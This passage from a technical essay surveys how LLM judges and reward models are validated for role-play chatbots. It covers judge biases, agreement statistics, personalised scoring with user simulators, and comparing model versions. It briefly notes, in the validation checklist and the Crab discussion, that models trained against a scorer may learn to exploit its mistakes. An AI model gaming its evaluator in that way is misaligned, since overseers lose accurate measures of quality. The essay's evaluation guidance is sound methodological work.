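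Testers can also give the judge a good answer for comparison. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of writing tasks, found that a high-quality reference answer did more than the rubric to align the judge's preferences with those of expert annotators. In role-play, the judge still has to treat the reference as one of many good replies.

For most apps, it makes sense to have the judge flag errors it can check against the text, and pick the better of two replies for qualities such as voice and pace.

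### Whether the judge can tell who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge must be able to recognise a character from the dialogue to assess how well a model plays that character. Otherwise, the judge may blame one character for another's behaviour, or praise a line that anyone could have said.

In their test, the judge sees two lines of dialogue, with the first speaker named and the second hidden. It divides 100% of its confidence among four possible speakers, each with a profile. Most of the items (26,208) come from 771 English novels, 1,658 come from Chinese scripts, and 699 come from a video series in which experts explain a subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. For the video items, the judge must work out which of the five levels the line belongs to.

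To make the test hard, three different programs each picked a wrong option whose profile closely resembled the right one. Zhou and colleagues also removed very short lines and any item on which an older model, Qwen-max, had more than 50% confidence in the right answer. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right speaker in 68.8% of items. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0%. GPT-4o, which many role-play tests have used as a judge, scored only 40.9%. Twenty students averaged 90.8% on a sample of 50 items.

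In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is. The hidden speaker answers that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Harry's thought suggests that the speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability because the reply sounded cautious and logical. A judge that makes this mistake might well give too much weight to tone when it scores a performance.

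The gap between people and models is less certain than it appears from the two percentages, because the students saw only items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Such items can still be easy for people, although Zhou and colleagues consider the choice conservative because the items were hard for a strong model. Nobody knows how people would do on the whole test. The students got 93% of the lines from novels right but only 60% of those from Chinese scripts, about the same as Gemini's score on all the script items. People's advantage may therefore not extend to every kind of dialogue, but this is weak evidence because the sample had only three script items.

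Some of the questions are also faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate options. In another, the answer marked correct is Tywin Lannister, although the paper's analysis of that question explains why the speaker must be his son Tyrion.

It is also debatable whether every judge needs this skill. In ordinary judging, the software labels each line with the speaker's name, so a judge that is bad at guessing speakers could still notice an error such as Berit stepping off the boat in the middle of the fjord. PersonaEval's task is much closer to judging voice, which requires recognising that a line sounds like Berit and not like any kind stranger. A low PersonaEval score is therefore more worrying for criteria such as voice than for error flags.

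Training a model to reason improved its accuracy as a judge. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for the similar Qwen2.5-32B. But OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored only 41.7%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 58.2%. Showing the judge a few solved examples improved its accuracy a little, and taking the majority of several answers from the same judge made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on role-play data made two Doubao models worse judges, so a model that plays characters well isn't necessarily good at judging them.

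The published results include no models newer than mid-2025. Newer judges would probably do better, since DeepSeek-V3 improved from 38.2% to 43.4% between two versions three months apart. The best evidence on judges from 2026 comes from direct comparisons with people's ratings.

### Where general reward models disagree with people

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, from December 2025, tests whether reward models and LLM judges prefer the same reply as people. Each item has a character profile, a conversation and two possible next replies. The items cover seven capabilities:

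- narrative: introducing a story, moving it forward and working in the user's ideas
- scene transition: changing the time or place smoothly
- role consistency: keeping the character's identity, tone and behaviour
- instruction following: doing what the user asks, or refusing in character
- safety: avoiding harmful content without breaking the scene
- multi-turn coherence: remembering and not contradicting earlier messages
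- attractiveness: holding the user's interest with expressive language

Random guessing would agree with people on 50% of pairs. The best general-purpose reward model agreed on 70.6%, GPT-4o on 69.1% and GPT-5 on 67.6%. CharacterRM, the scorer that Tu and colleagues trained for CharacterEval, agreed on only 61.1%. This suggests that such scorers may work less well on replies unlike those they were trained on.

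The results table suggests that role consistency is at least as weak as narrative, which the paper calls the weakest area. Averaged over the 16 general reward models, agreement was about 57% for role consistency, 60% for narrative and 66% for safety. A general reward model is therefore close to guessing when it judges fidelity to the character. The order of the two weakest areas isn't reliable, though, because the steps between scores in the table imply only about 50 to 70 pairs per capability, which means a single model's score could be off by about 12 points in either direction.

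These pairs should have been easy to judge, since three annotators reviewed every pair and, in one batch, only 172 of 1,000 candidates passed both an automatic filter and the human review. A model also reworded the better replies, most of which came from books and scripts, so that their style wouldn't reveal which replies were better. This reduced disagreement among annotators from 14.2% to 2.8%.

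The researchers, several of them at Tencent, then trained their own reward model, RoleRM. Annotators ranked five replies to the same message instead of scoring them, because the team expected scores for such subjective qualities to be noisier. Training the model only on pairs of neighbours in each ranking didn't work, probably because the differences were too small. Pairs that included the best or worst reply worked better, as did using every possible pair. RoleRM's choices matched people's on 88.3% of the test pairs, 18 percentage points more than the best general reward model.

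Part of that lead comes from the similarity between training and test. RoleRM was trained on rankings based on the same seven capabilities, and some of its training dialogues came from the same four datasets. The annotators' guidelines also favour replies that encourage further interaction. If all five replies are mediocre, the annotator should choose the one most likely to keep the dialogue going. That rule favours the confiding Berit over the curt one, so RoleRM's training already rewards engagement to some extent.

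### A scorer trained for role-play

He, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained a different scorer, also called RoleRM, a few months earlier in *Crab*. It scores each reply from 0 to 3 on fluency, relevance, the character's language, the character's knowledge, emotional expression and engagement. The team revised these criteria over three rounds of trial scoring. They dropped a ten-point scale because annotators disagreed too much when using it, and they dropped "empathy" because its scores varied widely and many dialogues gave no evidence of it.

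Llama 3 8B, a small model, was fine-tuned on most of 6,000 scored dialogues, and its scores were compared with people's on the rest. For the character's knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, compared with 0.17 for ChatGPT as a judge. For emotional expression, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.07. Neither model judged engagement well (0.14 and 0.11), since engagement is hard to see in a single reply.

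ChatGPT was generally too generous. When a character said "I have not yet made up my mind", it gave full marks for the character's language, knowledge, emotion and engagement, although the sentence shows none of these. In another dialogue, a character used the word "algorithms" inappropriately, and ChatGPT marked down the fluency of every later reply as well. Current models may not make these mistakes, but both are easy to test for.

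He et al. also built role-playing models, called Crab. One ranked first out of seven under their own scorer, but not under any of four other automatic scorers. The team had used their scorer to decide how to improve the models' training, so the models may have learned to produce what it scores highly. But the improvement was not purely an artefact of the scorer, because people ranked a Crab model first in 47.6% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and an older role-play model, where chance would be 33%.

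### Known biases

Judges tend to prefer whichever reply comes first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, swapping the two replies left the verdict on overall quality unchanged in only 70.3% of comparisons. In 16.4%, the judge chose the reply in first position both times, and in 5.4% it chose the one in second position both times. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* tested its judges this way.

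A judge's preference for longer replies is harder to correct for because people share it. When people in *PRIMEAPE* called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversation, measured a length preference of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people. Removing the judge's preference completely would therefore make it favour long replies less than people do. It is better to check whether the judge favours length more than the app's own raters do. Judges can also overrate short replies, as in Crab's example of full marks for an eight-word sentence.

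Some judges favour their own writing. This bias is difficult to prove because a strong model's replies may deserve their high scores, so *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' scores with people's scores for the same texts. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text even after a correction for length, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own on faithfulness. Role-play tests rarely measure this bias directly, but their results depend on the judge. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a study of characters who change over long dialogues, three judges scored the same replies and disagreed about which method portrayed the characters best.

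Peng and Chen found that famous names help models play a role, and judges likewise have difficulty with people they don't know. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Memory to Behavior*, where models imitated six little-known financial influencers from Taiwan. The researchers gave the judge the influencer's real reply and notes on the person's knowledge, style and typical reactions. The judge listed the flaws in the model's reply, rated the severity of each from 1 to 5, and subtracted five points from 100 for each level of severity. A reply with two flaws, of severity 3 and 2, would score 100 − 5 × (3 + 2) = 75.

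The judge's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.56). The judge scored a new role-play method 3 to 4 points higher than a simpler one for style and reactions, but people rated the two almost equally (3.68 and 3.67 out of 5), though their small comparison could have missed a real difference. The judge may also have favoured the new method because the software produced the judge's reference notes in the same way as the notes the method used to write replies.

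### Several judges, and no judge

A second judge from another company can show which verdicts are doubtful. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, each judge agreed with people on about 76% of pairs, excluding ties. The two judges agreed with each other on 74% of all pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with people 83.2% of the time. A tester could accept those verdicts and have people decide the rest. But two judges can share a bias, such as a preference for the first reply, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

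Some questions don't need a judge. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* has models run fantasy adventures with formal rules and grades the results entirely in code. Five scripted adventures test whether the game reaches its ending cleanly. In another 48 items, the model makes a single ruling, such as whether a spell works or whether a player can use equipment they don't own. Each model attempts everything three times. Grok 4.7 leads with 95 out of 100, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 93 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 92.

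The order of the top models could easily change, because the storytelling score is based on only 15 runs per model and one failed run lowers it by almost 7 points. The score also measures whether the story finishes properly, not whether it is told well. Still, the results don't depend on a judge's subjective ratings, and an app that tracks Berit's ferry could check in the same way whether she steps onto the quay too early.

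### What agreement figures mean

Suppose a judge and a person each choose the better reply in 100 pairs and agree on 70. That sounds good, but if each picks either side half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge's observed agreement is 0.7 and chance agreement is 0.5, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, or 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

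Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare, as it usually is with error flags. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which isn't about role-play, a judge agreed with people on 122 of 130 items (93.8%). But people had answered "yes" 122 times, so a program that always said "yes" would have done equally well. The judge recognised only one of the other eight cases, and its kappa was 0.18. A judge that looks for false refusals could perform just as poorly and still agree with people over 90% of the time.

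Kappa can also be hard to interpret without the underlying counts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of items in a general chat test, with a kappa of 0.511. These figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, but the study describes the three possible answers as evenly balanced, which would make chance agreement about 33% and kappa about 0.77. A table of how often each answer occurred would resolve the discrepancy.

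For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which shows whether the judge and people rank replies similarly, but not whether they give the same scores. A judge that scores every reply one point higher than people do has a perfect correlation with them, but it will pass replies that they would fail. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's errors and its agreement with people on pass or fail. Krippendorff's alpha is stricter than a correlation because it measures whether raters give the same score. By the usual guidance, an alpha of 0.8 is high and 0.667 is the minimum for cautious conclusions.

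The judge's figure means little without the agreement among people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing agents, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with two annotators' almost as well as the annotators' scores did with each other. These three studies from 2026 report both figures:

| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Facts to Insights* | Correlation of scores | 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.88 |
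| *RoleFUZZER*, all ratings | Share agreeing | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| *RoleFUZZER*, clear breaches | Share agreeing | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents*, without ties | Share agreeing | 76.3% | 65.1% |

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another because each person's ratings contain some noise, but this isn't always a reason to trust the judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbot replies about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The experts disagreed most on the most dangerous cases, and their disagreement was systematic because they followed different clinical approaches. If such experts rate a companion character's replies to someone in distress, their average score may represent none of their views. Raters can agree much more closely,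 as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine annotators' ratings correlated at 0.967 on average.

### Right about models, wrong about replies

Many papers defend a judge by showing that it ranks models much as people do. Ranking models is easier than judging single replies, because random errors cancel out when a model's score is averaged over many replies.

A judge can rank models well even if it can't tell which of two replies from the same model is better. Suppose that models' true average quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that the scores of one model's replies have a standard deviation of 1 point around its average. Suppose also that the judge and a person both get each model's average right, but that their scores for replies from the same model are unrelated. The correlation between their scores for single replies is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 1²),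 or about 0.08. If they average 100 replies per model, the variance from individual replies shrinks to a hundredth, and the correlation between their model averages is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9.

*CoPlay* (2026), a study of AI companions for video games, found something similar. The judge's ranking of 11 models on strategy had a correlation of 0.954 with people's ranking for remarks the companions made unprompted. The correlation was only 0.421 for replies to the player, partly because the models' averages were so close together. After the researchers excluded labels that neither of two raters had changed, the raters gave the same score for support in 45.3% of the remaining cases, with a kappa of 0.011. Poor agreement was expected because these were the disputed cases, but it shows that an excellent ranking of models is weak evidence of reliable scores on difficult replies.

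Models are also easier to rank when they differ a lot. Zong and colleagues report that when comparing how well two models played their characters, their judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 90–100% of the time. But each comparison was between whole stories, and one of the three pairs of models was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o.

A judge that is good only at ranking models can help a developer choose between them. It shouldn't label preference pairs for training, because each label compares two individual replies.

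### Validating a judge before using its scores

The details depend on the app, but a sound check could go like this:

1. Decide what the scores are for. Ranking versions, finding errors and labelling training pairs need different kinds of accuracy. Write down in advance how good the judge has to be.
2. Collect replies from the app's own characters and from the models under comparison. Include late replies from long conversations, immoral characters and enough examples of each rare error. With 100 pairs and 70% agreement, the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, which means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.6. With 400 pairs, the margin is half as wide.
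3. Have at least three people score every reply without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. People who see the verdict first tend to accept it. In *CoPlay*, reviewers confirmed 486 of the judge's 597 labels, and the researchers warn that this isn't independent agreement. *ArcANE* also let annotators see the judge's scores in one check, but added a blind study and compared the judge with three others.
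4. Measure how well the people agree. If they don't, rewrite the criterion or drop it. Their average can serve as a standard for the product as a whole, though it won't show what one particular user would like.
5. Run the judge on the same replies with the full card. Swap the order of each pair, add empty sentences to some replies, and change the names of famous characters. None of these changes should make a reply more likely to win.
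6. Compare the judge with people separately for each criterion, and at the level where its scores will matter. For error flags, report how many real errors it found and how many of its flags were false. *BenGER*'s main check, the alt-test, leaves out one person at a time and asks whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others.
7. Repeat the comparison with a judge from another company, especially if the first judge's maker also made one of the models under test.
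8. Revise the rubric on one part of the sample and do the final check on a part that nobody used for the revisions.
9. Repeat a smaller check whenever the judge model, the rubric or the kind of character changes. Even if nothing changes, people should go on reading some of the replies with the highest scores, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes will produce them there.

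## Scoring for one user rather than for users in general

A judge that passes all these checks still agrees only with an average reader. It would give Berit's confiding reply a single score, even though it would please some users and disappoint others. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (July 2026) presents PALATE, a test that scores models for individual users. Its designers also had each model hold its own conversation from the first message, because they found that a history written by someone else distorts the scores.

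### How a supplied history changes the score

The designers took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and kept the user's messages and the plot. A model then rewrote the character's side twice with the same facts, once in vivid, specific language and once in flat, repetitive language. In a scene on a ferry, for example, the vivid version might have the character, Berit, scrape salt off the window with her thumbnail before she answers, while the flat version might have her look at the sea and answer.

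Four models wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 with a general rubric. The replies averaged 4.64 after the good histories and 4.30 after the bad ones, a difference of about a third of a point. These averages are about 0.21 above and 0.13 below the score for the original conversations. The comparison with the originals is less reliable because their score comes from one shared set of 100 replies, not from a separate run of each model.

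Bad histories lowered some models' scores more than others'. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 0.57 points when the history was bad, while GPT-5.1 lost only 0.10. GPT-5.1 therefore led DeepSeek by 0.37 points after good histories and by 0.84 after bad ones. A benchmark with bad histories would show a gap between these two models more than twice as large as a benchmark with good histories would.

The judge might have scored replies higher because the history before them was good. To check, the designers showed it each reply with the other history. Replies written after a bad history scored 4.30 when the judge saw that history but only 3.85 when it saw the good one, so a good history made weak replies look worse. The difference in scores therefore comes from what the models write. A likely mechanism, which MiniMax describes from its own apps, is that a model copies the patterns in the text before it, so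 flaws spread through a long session.

The effect is partly a result of the design, because the histories were rewritten to score high or low on the judge's criteria. Histories from two real benchmarks would probably differ less. The problem still applies to every test that supplies the history, including CharacterEval, CharacterBench and the tests that FURINA builds. These tests are useful, and they are the more realistic kind for a company that replaces the model in the middle of its users' conversations, since the new model has to continue what the old one wrote. But they can't show how a model does in a story it has helped to write from the start.

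### A simulator and a rubric for each person

Five volunteers chatted in Chinese with characters of their choice, all played by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5. This produced 5,133 rated turns, about 1,000 per person. The designers set aside some whole conversations for testing and used the rest to build two things for each volunteer.

For the first, a user simulator, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately on each person's chats to write that person's next message, or to quit where the person would have. The simulators received no description of the person, so they had to learn any habits from the chats.

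The second was a personal rubric. A model received 50 replies the person had rated, with the surrounding messages, and compared high- and low-rated replies from similar situations. It then wrote down four things that matter to this person, what the person's typical reactions mean, and what separates, for example, a 4 from a 5. It was not allowed to use reply length as a criterion.

The rubrics differ in ways that would affect how each user judges Berit. User 2 likes awkward restraint, warmth that builds slowly through actions, and control over their own character. User 5 likes honest vulnerability and tenderness from a character who asks permission first. User 2 would probably enjoy "Bench is wet" until Berit makes the passenger get up and leave, while user 5 might well prefer to hear about Nils.

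To score a reply, the judge reads the personal rubric, the conversation, the reply and the user's next message, then estimates how likely each rating is. The score is the average of the ratings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the judge estimates a 10% chance of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.9.

### How closely the simulators resemble the people

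In the main realism test, a judge model had to pick a person's real next message over a simulated one, given examples of the person's real messages and a recent stretch of conversation. It chose the trained simulators' message 56.1% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. It chose the message from a general model instructed to play the user 18.0% of the time, and adding a written profile of the person raised this only to 24.2%.

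User 2's simulator fooled the judge 68.0% of the time, which means the judge usually found it more like user 2 than user 2's own messages. A figure above 50% doesn't indicate extra realism. The simulator may produce typical messages more reliably than a person does. The test was also fairly easy, because each message followed a real conversation, so the simulator's mistakes couldn't build up. It covered only written messages, not the decision to quit, which other simulators time badly.

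A simulated user also needs to do more than sound like the real one. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with real people who had brought airline and shop problems to an AI agent. The agent's successes and failures with the most human-sounding simulators did not necessarily match those it had with people. The equivalent question for PALATE is whether the simulated user 1 and the real one like the same models. Answering it would require the five volunteers to talk to all the models, which the designers considered too costly.

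### Predicting one person's ratings

The designers checked whether the personal rubrics predict the volunteers' ratings in held-out conversations. Most ratings were high (user 1's averaged 4.74), so a judge that gave every reply 4.7, whatever its quality, would make only small errors. The designers therefore took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the volunteer had rated differently, and counted how often the judge's scores put them in the same order as the volunteer's ratings. A tie counted as half, and guessing would score 0.500.

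| Rubric | Judge sees the user's next message | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yes | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.526 | 0.613 |
| Personal | No | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.658 | 0.585 | 0.494 | 0.551 |
| General | Yes | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.479 | 0.621 | 0.427 | 0.507 |
| General | No | 0.410 | 0.574 | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.480 |
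| MiniMax's criteria, reconstructed | No | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.463 | 0.582 | 0.461 | 0.467 |

The general rubric predicted what these users would enjoy no better than chance. The personal rubric did better on average, and adding the user's next message improved predictions further. Even at its best, though, the judge ordered only about 61 of 100 pairs correctly, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

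Two people account for most of that gain. The average for the other three is 0.537, and for user 2 the general rubric worked better than the personal one. The 20,477 pairs are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would be, because they come from 1,206 replies. Each reply appears in about 34 pairs, so one odd rating affects all of that reply's pairs.

The figure of 0.613 also depends on the real user's next message, but when PALATE ranks models, the simulator writes that message. If a simulated reaction is a weaker sign of the person's satisfaction than a real one, 0.613 overstates the accuracy of the personal scores in the ranking.

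No judge could reach 1.000, because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two assistant replies to their own questions. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. When they had first called that reply "slightly better", they preferred it again 58.6% of the time.

A judge could score higher than 68%. Suppose each choice matches a person's settled taste 80% of the time. Two choices will then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but a judge that always predicted the settled taste would be right 80% of the time. If the same were true of PALATE's volunteers, 0.613 would be a little over a third of the way from chance to the best possible score. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that noisy ratings explain only part of the shortfall.

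Automated judges are also poor at scoring replies for a particular user outside role-play. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores for personalised replies and people's ratings, and strong LLM judges did about as well. The paper concludes that, ideally, users should judge the replies personalised for them.

The low figure for MiniMax's criteria is weak evidence about Role-Play Bench itself, because PALATE's designers rebuilt the criteria from six published categories and applied them to single replies with their own judge, whereas MiniMax's test covers long conversations. The result does suggest that a given user may not like a reply even if it has no errors.

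### The ranking of 16 models

For the ranking, each of the five simulators talked to 16 models on the same ten character cards, twice, which made 1,600 conversations. GPT-5.5 judged each model in three ways: satisfaction under the personal rubrics, the general quality of single replies, and the quality of whole conversations. The overall score is the average of the three, converted to a scale with a maximum of 100. These are six of the 16 models:

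| Model | Overall (rank) | Single replies | Whole conversations | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.06 (1) | 4.73 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 3.43 | 3.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.82 (2) | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 3.53 | 3.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.88 (4) | 4.50 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.50 (6) | 4.53 | 3.85 | 4.23 | 3.64 | 4.21 | 3.28 | 3.89 |
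| Qwen3-Max | 76.34 (10) | 4.28 | 3.42 | 4.37 | 3.61 | 4.07 | 2.83 | 3.88 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 62.27 (14) | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

GPT-5.4 ranked first overall but did not rank first for any of the five users. Qwen3-Max ranked first for user 1 but only 13th for user 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for user 2, Claude Opus 4.8 for users 3 and 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for user 4.

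The scores don't support giving each user a different model. DeepSeek V4 Pro is never more than 0.07 points behind a user's best model, so a company that gave it to all five users would lose almost nothing. Each personal score is based on only 40 replies, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The same three models also came last for every user. The main danger for a company is picking a model such as Qwen3-Max, which suits some users very well and others badly.

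M2-her was one of those three, although it came first on MiniMax's own test. On PALATE's general rubric, it was among the best at avoiding the error of writing the user's actions for them (4.68 out of 5), which Role-Play Bench also counts. It scored poorly on varied language (2.46) and on giving the user something to respond to (2.62). A mismatch of styles may explain part of this, since MiniMax trained the model to be brief and plain, while PALATE's instructions call for two to four paragraphs with detailed descriptions. The volunteers had also rated only another model's replies.

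The ranking on personal satisfaction is more reliable than the ranking for whole conversations. When Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rescored a sample, their rankings correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.91 and 0.92 on personal satisfaction, but at only 0.70 and 0.53 for whole conversations. A different judge might therefore not rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 first for whole conversations.

No person has ranked all 16 models, so there is no human ranking to compare the personal scores with. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The simulators and rubrics come entirely from chats with DeepSeek V4 Flash. If that model never made a user laugh, the user's rubric probably won't include humour, and a funnier model will get no credit for it. The ten characters may also have appeared in the training chats, so the results might not hold for new characters. Newer models have superseded the leading ones here,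 and five people can't represent an app's users, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

### Evidence from more people

To look for differences in taste, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. They then compared each user's ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method from chess, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from all of a user's votes at once.

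They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users. But these users asked about 59 questions each on average, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six votes per user. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes could easily get different rankings. Bradley–Terry is especially unstable here, because a model that happens to win all its votes gets an extreme score. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 on the same votes suggests at least some of the disagreement is noise.

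*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model can imitate one evaluator, though not on role-play tasks. In the study, 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements about which of two assistant replies was more helpful, or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. A model then saw a few of one annotator's choices and had to predict others by the same annotator. In some versions the examples included the annotator's spoken reasons, recorded while they watched a replay of their own session, and in others a log of their clicks and scrolling.

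The recommended version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, with eight examples from the annotator and the reasons. It predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness judgements, 9.9 percentage points more than the same model without examples, and 55.8% of the helpfulness judgements, a gain of 5.8 points. Random guessing would get 33.3%. Including the reasons helped the most, while including the click logs often made predictions worse. Across all versions, using another annotator's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the examples did provide some information about the individual annotator.

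Averaged over all 64 versions, the model's predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted their answer correctly about 36% of the time. He, Qi and colleagues point out that a judge that always followed the majority would get none of these cases right, while random guessing would get a third of them right. The annotators who disagreed with the majority most often, whom an average score serves worst, were also the hardest to predict.

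Because these judges are so inaccurate, an app would probably do better to compare groups of users than to predict each user's preferences. MiniMax found that even niche characters keep loyal users, and it warns that a model tuned to the average would lose what those users value. Developers could score a new version separately with users who like slow stories and users who like fast ones, to notice when it gets worse for one group while the average rises. Asking some of these users why they liked or disliked a reply would also help, but it takes longer. In PERSONAJUDGE, a choice took about six minutes with an explanation and about one minute without.

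## Comparing a new version with the old one

Suppose a developer has retrained the model that plays Berit so that she confides in passengers less readily, and wants to know whether the new version is better. There are three common ways to find out, each slower and more expensive than the one before:

| Test | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores on unseen prompts | Whether the qualities the developer chose to measure have changed | Whether people notice the change or like it |
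| Blind side-by-side comparison by people | Which version's replies people prefer when they see both | What users do when they see only one version |
| Live A/B test | Whether the new version changes how much people use the app | Why it does, and whether the change is good for them |

### Automatic scores on unseen prompts

Both versions reply to the same prompts, and a judge, a reward model or a simple program scores the replies. Neither version may have seen the prompts in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta regularly took new test prompts from recent conversations and kept them out of the training data. It also tracked simple measures such as reply length, emoji use and false refusals.

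A reward model that guided the training is a poor test of the result, because the new version was trained to score highly on it. Meta therefore also calculated win rates with a second reward model that hadn't guided the reinforcement learning. This helps, but two reward models trained on similar preferences can make the same mistakes.

Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each prompt and averaging these differences, which removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. If the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the method halves the variance of the result, as doubling the number of prompts would.

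Checking many measures makes a false alarm more likely. With 12 unrelated measures and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison made, including those the developer might not want to report. A simpler precaution is to name the deciding measure in advance.

### Who chooses the reply that continues the conversation

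In a side-by-side test, a rater reads Berit's card and chats with her as the passenger. After each message, the rater sees one reply from each version, unlabeled and in random order, and picks the better one. Only one of the two replies can stay in the conversation, so the tester needs a rule for choosing it.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, continued each conversation with the reply the rater preferred. This feels natural to the rater, but the preferred version then writes most of the history, and the other version has to continue in a style that isn't its own. Nie and colleagues continued with a randomly chosen reply so that the history wouldn't favour either version, but raters then often have to carry on from a reply they have just rejected.

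Under either rule, each version usually writes part of the conversation history, which makes faults that develop gradually, such as repetition, harder to notice. Raters can look for these faults by comparing two complete conversations, one with each version.

Smith and colleagues tried both approaches on chatbots that are now obsolete. In one test, they compared a model fine-tuned on dialogue with the same model without that training. When raters chose between the models reply by reply, the fine-tuned model won 82% of replies, and it won more replies than the other model in 93% of conversations. When raters compared whole conversations, it won only 70%, probably because nonsensical replies were more obvious to someone in the middle of the chat.

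Win rates also changed as the conversation went on. In another comparison, a large model won only 26% of first replies against a smaller one, but 62% of sixth replies. It may have done worse at first because it began with a greeting less often. These figures are rough, since there were only about 40 judgements for each position. Even so, a test that used only first replies would probably have favoured the smaller model.

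### Ties and sample size

Raters often can't choose. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report that roughly 30–40% of comparisons were draws in three sets of data from Chatbot Arena. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the new Berit wins 364, the old one wins 336 and 300 are ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tests three ways of counting ties, which here would give three different win rates:

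- Leaving out the ties gives 364/700 = 52%.
- Counting each tie as half a win for each version gives (364 + 150)/1,000 = 51.4%.
- Counting every tie against the new version, a deliberately pessimistic rule, gives 364/1,000 = 36.4%.

The developer should choose the rule for handling ties before seeing the results and report the number of ties. Two studies of Chatbot Arena data disagree about what a tie means. Tang and colleagues found that ties were more common on very easy questions and that how closely matched the models were made almost no difference, while Lee found considerably more ties between closely matched models. It would help to let raters say whether both replies were good or both were bad, since a tie between two dull versions of Berit means the character still needs work.

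Lee also gives a formula for the number of decisive judgements (those that aren't ties) needed to detect a difference. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × δ²)

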